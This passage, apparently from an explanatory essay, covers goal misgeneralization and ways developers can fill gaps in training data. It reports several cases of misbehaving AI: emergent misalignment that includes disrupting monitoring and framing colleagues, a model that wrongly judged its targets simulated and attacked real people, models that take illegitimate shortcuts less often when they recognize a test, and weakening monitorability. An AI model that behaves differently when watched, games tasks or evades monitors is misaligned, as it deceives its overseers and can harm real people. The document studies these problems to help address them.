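The maze agents started with random weights, but a language model has many possible behaviours before reinforcement learning begins. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as

π_w(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x),

where x is a prompt, y is a response, each πᵢ is a complete policy that may behave differently on different kinds of prompt, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. They suppose that training leaves the policies alone and changes only their weights. If each wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and training moves the numbers ηᵢ in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, then

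dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the average training reward of policy i and r̄ is that of the whole mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. They also prove that if two policies share the highest reward, the one that was likelier at the start gains on the other.

Suppose a model follows a proxy policy 60% of the time, the intended policy 30% of the time, and an incompetent policy 10% of the time. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the incompetent one earns 0, so r̄ is 0.9. At first, η rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the proxy and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the intended policy. The proxy's lead therefore grows, even though both policies earn the same reward. If the incompetent policy were absent, r̄ would be 1 and the weights would not change. Under these dynamics, training that removes incompetence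 also increases the lead of whichever capable policy was already ahead.

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a real model of this kind from Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. They labelled each multiple-choice question A or B. One policy, "Alice", answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of examples from both policies, so that it began its responses with each name about half the time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. Training only on label B had the reverse effect.

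The model could still answer, but it had come to act as Alice almost every time, and Alice refuses under label B. A policy that answers under both labels would have earned as much reward as Alice, but the starting mixture did not include one. Accuracy did not double when Alice's share did, because the researchers measured it by taking the model's most likely answer, which magnified small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

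In another of their experiments, two policies really were tied. Each prompt included a year, and three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The 2024 policy supplied 80% of the fine-tuning examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. Reinforcement learning on prompts from 2025 then rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally. After this training, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time, which is at least four times as often as it followed the 2026 policy, compared with a ratio of three to one in the examples. Further training on prompts from 2026 moved 96% of the weight to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on prompts from 2027 remained at zero throughout.

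Barzdukas and colleagues describe the construction as artificial, with explicit labels and policies that identify themselves by name. They do not expect natural failures to look much like this. They present the models as proof that such failures can exist, which leaves open how often ordinary pretraining produces a mixture with the same structure.

### Narrow examples and broad behaviour

Fine-tuning on natural-looking examples can also bring out behaviour that the examples do not contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be malicious". The examples contain only requests for code, so they include no cases that would distinguish the two rules.

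Even harmless examples can have this effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) introduced a set of answers that express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou et al., 2026), GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these answers had an average misalignment of 0.49, against 0.03 for the original model. The average covers untruthful answers, harmful answers to open-ended questions, and readiness to disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague in a fictional workplace. Tan et al. found no such change when they fine-tuned a model on popular tastes instead.

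The broad behaviour appears to draw on something the model acquired before the harmful fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations before any such fine-tuning. The rate of broad misalignment after fine-tuning was normally 27.7%, but it was 0.0% when the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4%.

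The narrow rule may be hard to reach by changing the training procedure alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control the size of updates at each stage. They found no run that fitted the advice equally well and was meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere. They also cite earlier work in which the general solution was more efficient and stable than the narrow one, which suggests a preference for simplicity. The model's activations before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation between questions in alignment scores after fine-tuning. The rest depended on other factors, including the choice of fine-tuning data.

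But these models may not have adopted a broad rule. Tagade and colleagues asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" a hundred times each, and most gave many different answers that often failed to name the right developer. They conclude that fine-tuning destabilized the model's usual character rather than giving it a coherent malicious one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the reason for the broad generalization contested, and adds that the usual measure changes substantially with the judge and the threshold and does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

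### Prompts that change which trait a model learns

A few words of context can change what a model learns from the same responses. When the insecure code appears in training as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappears. Tan and colleagues used this effect deliberately. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Neither trait ever appeared without the other, and the model learned to use both, even when answering unrelated questions.

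Tan and colleagues then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and tested the model without it. The model answered in English and often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait it describes less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

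In the same way, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about tastes. The instruction's content mattered: a placebo that resembled an effective instruction but did not mention the insecure code did not have this effect. The method does not remove the broad behaviour completely, because a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring it out in testing.

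*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) uses mathematical examples that fit several rules and adds a written description of the task to the training signal. The description helps the model select the intended rule.

### Documents that supply a motive

Developers can also try to shape a model's tendencies before fine-tuning. In alignment midtraining, they continue pretraining on documents that describe how an AI should behave and why. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents determine which of two motives a model learns when both fit the same examples equally well.

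Their models assign trading crews to voyages in a fictional world, guided by one of two motives. One is to minimize cost, and the other is to follow a charter that never mentions cost and gives priority, among qualified crews, to those with the fewest voyages that year. Each model first read documents about dispatchers with one of these motives, then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. The researchers then tested it on cases where the motives led to different choices. In a second condition, they replaced 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive.

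| Motive in the documents | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour low cost | 13% |
| Low cost | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Low cost | 2% favour the charter | 46% |

When the examples were completely ambiguous, the documents largely determined the outcome for either motive. But a few conflicting examples could outweigh 190 million tokens of documents.

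The result also depended on the training method. In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

Documents were less effective for rules that the examples never demonstrated. In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Documents that covered all seven raised compliance with the remaining two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

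Other studies disagree about how well documents work. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report that a model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare after training on documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since the documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the answers 0.19 million (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026). *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that documents about factory farming and other subjects changed a model's opinions on directly related questions but not its behaviour on downstream tasks. Conversations that expressed political preferences did affect behaviour on such tasks.

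### Whether pretrained models can be trusted to fill the gaps

Some of these findings support the view that gaps in the training data matter less for language models than for agents in mazes. Pretraining data includes a great deal of text about what people want, so a pretrained model may usually extend incomplete examples as the developer intended. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, is perhaps the best example. Ngo and colleagues recount that its developers trained it on human feedback to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. The feedback fitted both "follow instructions" and "follow instructions in English", and the model acquired the first, more useful goal. The experiment with the security course likewise suggests that models respond to an example's apparent purpose as well as its content. There is also evidence that developers can influence these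 tendencies in advance. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a study in which pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs made models behave better, and the effect persisted through later training.

The opposing view is that the developer is relying on an assumption nobody has tested for the gap in question. Ngo and colleagues argue that a model can understand what its developers want without adopting it as a goal, because training selects for low error and simple goals, not for desirable ones. InstructGPT is an example of this problem too, because it also gave competent answers to questions its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture by Shah and colleagues that this was goal misgeneralization. A general goal of following instructions would explain both the French answers and the advice on committing crimes.

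The unpopular tastes also make the optimistic view harder to defend, since few developers would expect a liking for bad music to make a model more willing to frame a colleague. A good prior can also weaken when later rewards oppose it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained models to follow a written constitution that prohibited serious harm, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, against 82% for a model without the constitution. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Changing the reasons the constitution gave for its rules made little difference. Because the reward in this experiment distinguished between the goals, the result shows how durable a prior is, not how a model chooses between goals that fit the data equally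 well.

The evidence shows that pretraining can reliably resolve an ambiguity in particular cases, and that researchers found out which way by testing the missing combination. It does not support "usually", because nobody has counted how models fill a representative sample of gaps. The prior from pretraining may be a good reason to expect the intended goal, especially if the alternative is as contrived as "follow instructions in English". But like the analyst's belief about the hormone, it is an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

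Talking to a model cannot confirm which objective it learned. Baines and colleagues compared the two models that had read about the charter. One followed it in 90% of the test cases and the other in 13%, yet in conversation both recalled its clauses equally well and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

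## Adding the missing variation or narrowing the claim

A developer who finds a gap in the training data can add the missing situations, or limit any claim about the agent to the situations that the data cover. Adding the situations keeps the claim broad, but the developer must produce them and score them correctly. Limiting the claim requires neither, but it leaves open how the agent behaves in the situations that the data don't cover. For some gaps neither response is enough, and the developer has to rely on an assumption.

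### Randomizing features that always occur together

The simplest repair is to change the program that generates the training situations so that the goal no longer correlates with the proxy. If a level generator draws the coin's position independently of everything else, every combination of position, layout and enemies has a positive probability. The coin's position then doesn't depend on any proxy, so the developer doesn't need to know which one the agent would otherwise have learned, whereas hand-made levels separate only the goals that somebody thought of.

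Not every level needs to be randomized. Keeping the coin at the end in half of them lets the agent keep practising the familiar case. Some random combinations will be useless, like the mazes whose walls cut off the cheese, and others will be absurd, like pregnant ninety-year-olds in randomly combined medical records. An agent may learn that such cases are artificial and treat real cases differently.

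Somebody first has to notice that two features always occur together, and a language model can help. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo samples of the agent's paths and a description of the maze in which Langosco and colleagues had kept the cheese near one corner. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

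The researchers assumed that they could not obtain the true reward in other mazes. They ran the partly trained agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of its paths, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with this reward model. In the test mazes, it earned more reward than an ordinary agent for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region. It did no better when the region had size 1, which kept the cheese in the corner throughout training. In this case, the reward model had learned from mazes with cheese in other places, but the agent had never trained in a maze where going to the corner would have reduced its reward.

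### Choosing environments that split the candidate goals

Random levels include many in which all the remaining candidate goals lead to the same behaviour. If each trial is expensive, it is better to choose environments where the candidates disagree. Amin and Singh prove how few trials an observer would need with complete freedom to design them. Their procedure finds the reward of every state for an agent that always acts optimally:

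1. Arrange the states in pairs. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner, so its choice reveals which state has the higher reward. One environment can contain all the pairs, so a single trial eliminates half of the states.
2. Repeat this with the winners until only the best state remains. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state s, offer the agent a gamble. One action keeps it in s. The other sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α, or to the best state with probability 1 − α.
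4. If the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, an agent that takes the gamble values s at no more than 1 − α. An agent that refuses values it at no less. Adjust α for each state and repeat, which halves every remaining range at once.

With 64 states, this takes 6 trials to find the best state, 6 to find the worst, and 7 to determine the other rewards to within 0.01, or 19 in total. With about a million states, it takes 47. The number of trials grows only logarithmically with the number of states divided by the permitted error.

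Amin and Singh consider such complete control over the environment unrealistic. Also, a trained network that has only played one game may be incompetent in an environment built around gambles, in which case its choices would reveal little about its goal.

They therefore also study an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their greedy method tracks all the reward functions still compatible with the agent's behaviour. For each environment on the list, it calculates how much of this set the next observation would eliminate at minimum, and it selects the environment where this minimum is largest. The observer watches the agent there, removes the reward functions that no longer fit, and chooses again.

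The greedy method works well because trying an environment later in the sequence never eliminates more candidates than trying it earlier. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in n trials, the greedy method comes within ε of that reduction after at most n × ln(V/ε) trials, where V is an upper limit on the size of the original set. For example, if ε is 1% of V and the best strategy needs 10 trials, the greedy method needs at most about 46. The exact calculation is usually impossible, so Amin and Singh approximate it by sampling environments and rewards.

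The idea was tested on agents in a 10-by-10 grid where one square had a reward of 10, five squares had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The experimenter could only add or remove walls. With observations of an agent in only one maze, the best standard method tested still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 points. Choosing further mazes to narrow the set of candidate rewards was effective at identifying the true ones.

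These trials reveal a finished agent's goal but do not change it. A developer can also train agents in the chosen environments, provided that the reward there favours the intended goal. In CoinRun, one level could be enough to show which of the three proxies an agent follows, if the coin were to the left of the starting point, the wall directly above the starting point, and an open path to the right.

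### Training on the levels with the most regret

A developer who has no list of candidate goals can let the training process search for levels where the agent falls short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this approach in their three mazes. It depends on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score of the current policy:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

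A low score alone would be a poor guide to which mazes to train in. If walls cut off the cheese, every mouse scores 0 and training is pointless. Regret is also 0, because no policy could have done better. If the mouse could have reached the cheese but went to the corner, its regret is close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that concentrating training on levels with low scores instead of high regret can still lead to goal misgeneralization when no policy can earn much reward in some levels.

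Ordinary training minimizes the average regret over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest under the distribution that is worst for it. In practice, the process alternates between selecting levels and training on them:

1. Generate new levels, estimate the current policy's regret in each, and store those with the highest regret.
2. Train the policy on stored levels, and update the regret estimates.
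3. In the more flexible method, called ACCEL, make small random changes to these levels and store the new versions if their regret is high.
4. Return to the first step. As the policy improves in one kind of level, its regret there falls and other levels take their place.

If the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner accumulate in the store until the mouse learns to look for the cheese, so nobody has to identify the proxy in advance.

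In theory, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum also scores within ε of the best possible score in deployment, however often distinguishing levels occur there. This guarantee assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so it has zero regret under every distribution. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has regret of at most ε under any distribution, including the one in deployment.

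As shown earlier, ordinary training with a slack of 2% may return a mouse that loses the whole reward in 1% of levels. But its regret is 1 under a distribution made up only of those levels, so it is not a near-optimal minimax policy. The guarantee covers only levels that the developer's system can represent, and it holds only if training finds a near-optimal minimax policy.

The experiments compared two ways of measuring regret. The exact measure uses the best possible score, found by solving each maze with a graph algorithm. The estimated measure uses the highest score any version of the agent has achieved in that maze, which is all developers would have in most real tasks.

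| Training method | Result in the three mazes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Needed distinguishing levels in about 10%, 1% and 10% of training |
| ACCEL with exact regret | Robust at every positive share tested, down to 0.001% |
| ACCEL with estimated regret | Worse than ordinary training in keys and chests |
| ACCEL when the share is zero | Could succeed only if its edits were able to create distinguishing levels |

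In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods were robust when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The estimated measure failed in keys and chests because the agent is unlikely to score highly by accident in levels with few chests. If no version of the agent has ever done well in a level, its highest past score is low, and the level seems to offer nothing to learn. The estimate is therefore least reliable in levels where the agent has most consistently pursued the wrong goal.

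All of these methods assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If it isn't, a search for high regret may do more harm than ordinary training. For example, the engineer who overlooks a certain timing bug gives an honest agent 0 for calling such code faulty. The agent could have got 1, so its measured regret is as high as possible. This bug might appear too rarely in ordinary training to affect the agent, but minimax-regret training would collect examples of it until the agent learned to say what the engineer believes. A developer should therefore check the reward on a sample of the levels the method selects before using it.

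### Changing the question

Medical researchers often cannot add the missing cases, so they change what they estimate. Petersen and colleagues list four ways to do this. They describe each as a trade-off between staying close to the original question and being able to identify an answer, and they recommend making that trade-off systematically. Each option has a counterpart for a trained agent.

| Option | In a medical study | For a trained agent |
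|---|---|---|
| Restrict the sample | Leave out patients who could receive only one treatment | Use the agent only in covered situations |
| Drop covariates | Stop adjusting for some characteristic | Treat a feature as irrelevant to the agent's goal |
| Alter the intervention | Ask about a smaller or more flexible change in treatment | Limit the agent's actions or expand its use gradually |
| Assume a model | Summarize the effects with a simple curve | Assume the goal carries over from covered situations |

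Dropping a covariate is safe only if it doesn't matter. In the original heart study, an analyst who ignored the patients' condition would have concluded that transplants were harmful. Unlike medical researchers, developers can hide the feature from the agent. A mouse that cannot perceive the dish cannot learn to follow it. But hiding a feature fails if other inputs reveal it, and it may deprive the agent of information it needs. A coding agent that never saw any tests could not aim to pass them, but it would probably also write worse repairs.

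Assuming a model to extrapolate across a gap in the training data keeps the claim broad and takes no work to implement. This may be reasonable for a language model whose pretraining favours the intended goal, but the disagreements in the previous section show that the developer should have evidence about the particular gap.

### How trimming changes a claim

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns that restricting the sample, also known as trimming, limits the conclusion to a subpopulation with sufficient overlap. To illustrate how large this change may be, suppose the coding company from the audit expects four kinds of program in deployment and tests the agent on tasks where the visible tests would miss the fault. The second column gives the expected mix of such tasks in deployment.

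| Kind of program | Expected per 1,000 tasks | Number of tests | Fault repaired in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 500 | 400 | 98% |
| Data scripts | 300 | 60 | 90% |
| Payments | 150 | 5 | 60% |
| Machine control | 50 | 0 | Unknown |

If the test rates hold in deployment, the agent will repair 490 + 270 + 90 = 850 of the 950 tasks in the first three groups. Its success rate over all 1,000 tasks is then somewhere between 85% and 90%, by the worst-case calculation described earlier. The company can get a single number by leaving out groups with too few tests, but the number depends on where it draws the line:

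- With at least 1 test per group, the claim covers 950 tasks and the rate is 89.5%.
- With at least 50 tests, it covers 800 tasks and the rate is 95%.
- With at least 100 tests, it covers 500 tasks and the rate is 98%.

The agent is the same in all three cases. The rate rises because the stricter rules leave out the groups where the agent did worse, including payments and machine control, where a mistake could do the most damage. A statement that "the agent repairs the fault in 95% of cases" is accurate only if it also names the excluded programs.

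A medical researcher can narrow a study by excluding patients from the analysis, but a developer needs a filter that keeps the agent away from the excluded tasks. Suppose the company excludes payments and machine control, and its filter misses 5% of those 200 tasks. The agent then handles 810 tasks, and 10 of them, or 1.2%, fall outside the claim. The company should test the filter separately, on programs it didn't use to build the filter.

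### Smaller interventions

Changing the intervention can avoid an overlap violation without excluding anyone. *A practical illustration of the importance of realistic individualized treatment rules* considers the effect of vigorous exercise on mortality among the elderly. In the usual comparison, everyone hypothetically exercises at the same level, which is unrealistic for people with serious health problems. A realistic rule would assign vigorous exercise only to people who could plausibly do it.

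Díaz, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies*, develop methods for interventions that start from the treatment each person would have received anyway. One of their examples raises daily exercise to 30 minutes for people who do less, and leaves everyone else alone. Another adds a fixed amount δ to a person's treatment a, but only where this is feasible:

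new treatment = a + δ if a ≤ u − δ, and a otherwise,

where u is the highest value that occurs among people with the same history. If u is 400 and δ is 50, a patient at 300 moves to 350, but a patient at 380 stays at 380. The analyst never asks about values above 400, where there are no data.

Overlap then has to hold only for treatments that the new rule could assign. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023), in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, write this weaker condition as

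if q(a | l) > 0, then f(a | l) > 0,

where f is the probability of treatment a in the data for people with history l, and q is its probability under the new rule. This has the same form as the condition for training data, with q in the place of deployment. One kind of rule always satisfies it. If f is the current probability of treatment, multiplying the odds by δ gives

q = δf / (δf + 1 − f).

With δ = 2, a probability of 50% becomes 67% and a probability of 2% becomes 3.9%. A probability of zero stays at zero, so the rule never assigns a treatment that the data lack.

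Wen and colleagues apply a related rule to PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. Comparing "always treat" with "never treat" would violate overlap because some groups hardly ever start the medication. Modest increases in its use are also more relevant to policy. But studying a modest increase doesn't answer the original question of what would happen if everyone took the medication. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Continuous Interventions through Data-Adaptive Strategies* (2025) makes this objection to both weighting and modified policies, and proposes a "most feasible" intervention that is easier to interpret.

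A developer can apply the same idea by using an agent more where it already works, without introducing new kinds of task. Limiting the agent's actions can also help. The trading agent described earlier learned from recorded prices, which its orders could not affect, so its training did not determine whether it would learn to prefer a high share price for its own sake. If the developer permits only orders too small to move the market, the price stays outside the agent's control, and such a preference can have little effect on its behaviour. The developer can then make a claim about small orders but still has no evidence about large ones.

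### Asking for help outside the covered cases

An agent could pause and ask a person instead of refusing every task outside the training data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this alternative for cases where developers cannot reach any distinguishing levels before deployment. They cite 2024 work by Trinh and others on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action.

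Suppose a question costs $20 of an engineer's time and a wrong repair costs $2,000. Asking is worthwhile if the probability of a wrong repair exceeds 20/2,000 = 1%. In a covered group, the company can estimate this probability from tests. In an uncovered group, the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a cautious company would ask every time. Asking about all 50 machine-control tasks in every 1,000 tasks would cost $1,000.

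The detector must respond to new combinations as well as new objects. A CoinRun agent has seen many coins and has often been in the middle of a level, so a detector that checks each feature separately would not flag a coin in the middle. The detector should also be separate from the agent's decisions, because an agent with the wrong goal may be confident about pursuing it and may not request help.

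Asking the expert also produces training data, because each answer shows what the intended goal requires in a situation that training lacked. The developer can add these answers to the next training set, so a restriction can be temporary if the answers are reliable and the agent's requests cover the full range of missing situations.

### Simulated deployment and models that recognize tests

Developers have to simulate deployment when the missing situations lie in the future or have consequences too serious to risk. A simulation restores overlap only if the agent cannot tell it from real use. Let D be 1 in real use and 0 in a simulation, and let o be everything the agent observes. The relevant propensity score is P(D=1 | o), the probability that a situation is real given those observations. If this is always 0 or 1, the agent could follow one policy in simulations and another in real use without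 losing any reward in training.

The classifier inequality from the audit applies here too. If a classifier distinguishes simulated from real situations with 97% accuracy, at most 0.03/0.1 = 30% of situations can have a score between 0.1 and 0.9. A developer can run this check with recordings of real use, though the agent may find clues that the classifier missed.

AI models have become better at recognizing tests as they have become more capable, as cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. But a model that often suspects a test might be equally suspicious in real use, in which case its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, Anthropic's Claude Mythos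 5 attempted a supply-chain attack against real people unconnected to the task. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the evaluation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

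Testing whether the suspicion changes behaviour requires a separate experiment. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) took a task in which models could use an illegitimate shortcut and added a sentence at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

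This experiment varies the cue while keeping the task the same, as an overlap problem requires. But it covers only one task, and peralice describes the work as tentative. An explicit announcement may also affect a model differently from subtle signs of a test. Still, the result shows that good behaviour in an obvious test can be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour, including attacks on simulated people, as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated and nobody would be harmed. Mythos 5 reasoned that its situation was simulated when its targets were real.

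Developers can make simulations more convincing by building them from records of real use and removing artificial details. They can also monitor the agent after release, which provides evidence from the situations missing in training. Typically, another AI model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop harmful actions before they take effect. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-release tests of models, reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Because monitoring provides evidence only once the agent is in use, it is safer to begin with tasks where mistakes can be reversed.

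### Evidence from inside the network

Two networks can behave identically in every training situation but process those situations differently, so their internal activations can provide information that their behaviour does not. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of evidence more attention in its safety work because a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as more of its thinking happens without being put into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

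Lindsey therefore thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's internal activations directly. The team also investigates incidents of model misbehavior, which often depends on understanding what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

One application is to look for test awareness that a model does not express. Anthropic did this in its audit of Mythos 5.2, which cheema discusses. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If awareness made the model more careful, the audit would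 make it look safer than it is, but the 43% figure alone does not show that it did.

Evidence from a model's activations can also have an overlap problem. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier, to detect from a CoinRun agent's activations whether the agent is approaching the coin. If the coin is at the end of the level in every example, the probe may detect the end of the level instead. To know what the probe measures, the researcher needs examples with the coin elsewhere, or other agents whose goals are already known.

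The error rates of a tool determine how much its result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks the intended goal and the proxy are equally likely, and a tool detects the proxy in 80% of the agents that have it but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. If the tool finds nothing, the probability of the proxy falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

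This evidence is useful but far from decisive. The calculation also requires that the error rates hold for the agent in question, but the developer may have measured them on smaller networks with simpler goals.

### A decision for one system

The coding company now has to decide whether to add the missing variation to its agent's training data or narrow its claim about the agent. It can measure the true quality of a repair with its hidden check, except for machine-control programs, where some faults appear only on a running machine. It has found gaps in the tests for payments and machine control, and it doesn't know whether the agent treats customers' programs the same way as test programs. Its audit also showed that a filter had removed every task in which a correct repair fails the visible tests.

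The company adds new data for payments because they make up 15% of the expected tasks where the visible tests would miss the fault, and it can produce more of them cheaply. It takes payment programs with known faults and deletes the visible test that would catch each fault. This gives 600 new tasks, half for training and half for testing. The company also changes the filter to keep any task whose model solution passes the hidden check, even if the solution fails the visible tests. Both changes rely on the hidden check being correct, so engineers first inspect a sample of its results.

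Suppose the retrained agent repairs the fault in 291 of the 300 new test tasks, or 97%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 98%. The company repeats its earlier tests as well, because retraining could have changed the agent's behaviour elsewhere, and finds the same rates as before for web pages and data scripts. Over the three covered groups, the expected success rate is now

(490 + 270 + 145.5) / 950 ≈ 95%.

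The company restricts the agent's use for machine control and sends these tasks to engineers. It could build a simulator, but it would have no reliable reward for faults that appear only on real machines. In a separate test, the filter that recognizes machine-control tasks misses 4% of them, so about 2 of the 50 in every 1,000 tasks will still reach the agent. The company accepts this risk because an engineer must approve any change before it runs on a machine.

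The company still has to assume that the agent behaves the same way outside tests. To support this assumption, it gives the agent the same 500 tasks with and without a sentence announcing a test. The agent repairs the fault in 95% of cases both times, but this rules out only a large effect of that sentence. An engineer also reviews a random sample of the repairs the agent makes for customers each week.

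The company's published claim could read: "In web, data and payment programs, when the visible tests miss a fault, we expect the agent to repair it about 95% of the time. This assumes the agent behaves the same way on customers' programs as it did on our tests. We do not use it for machine control." If the weekly reviews show a clearly lower rate, the company withdraws the claim and looks for a difference between its tests and its customers' programs.
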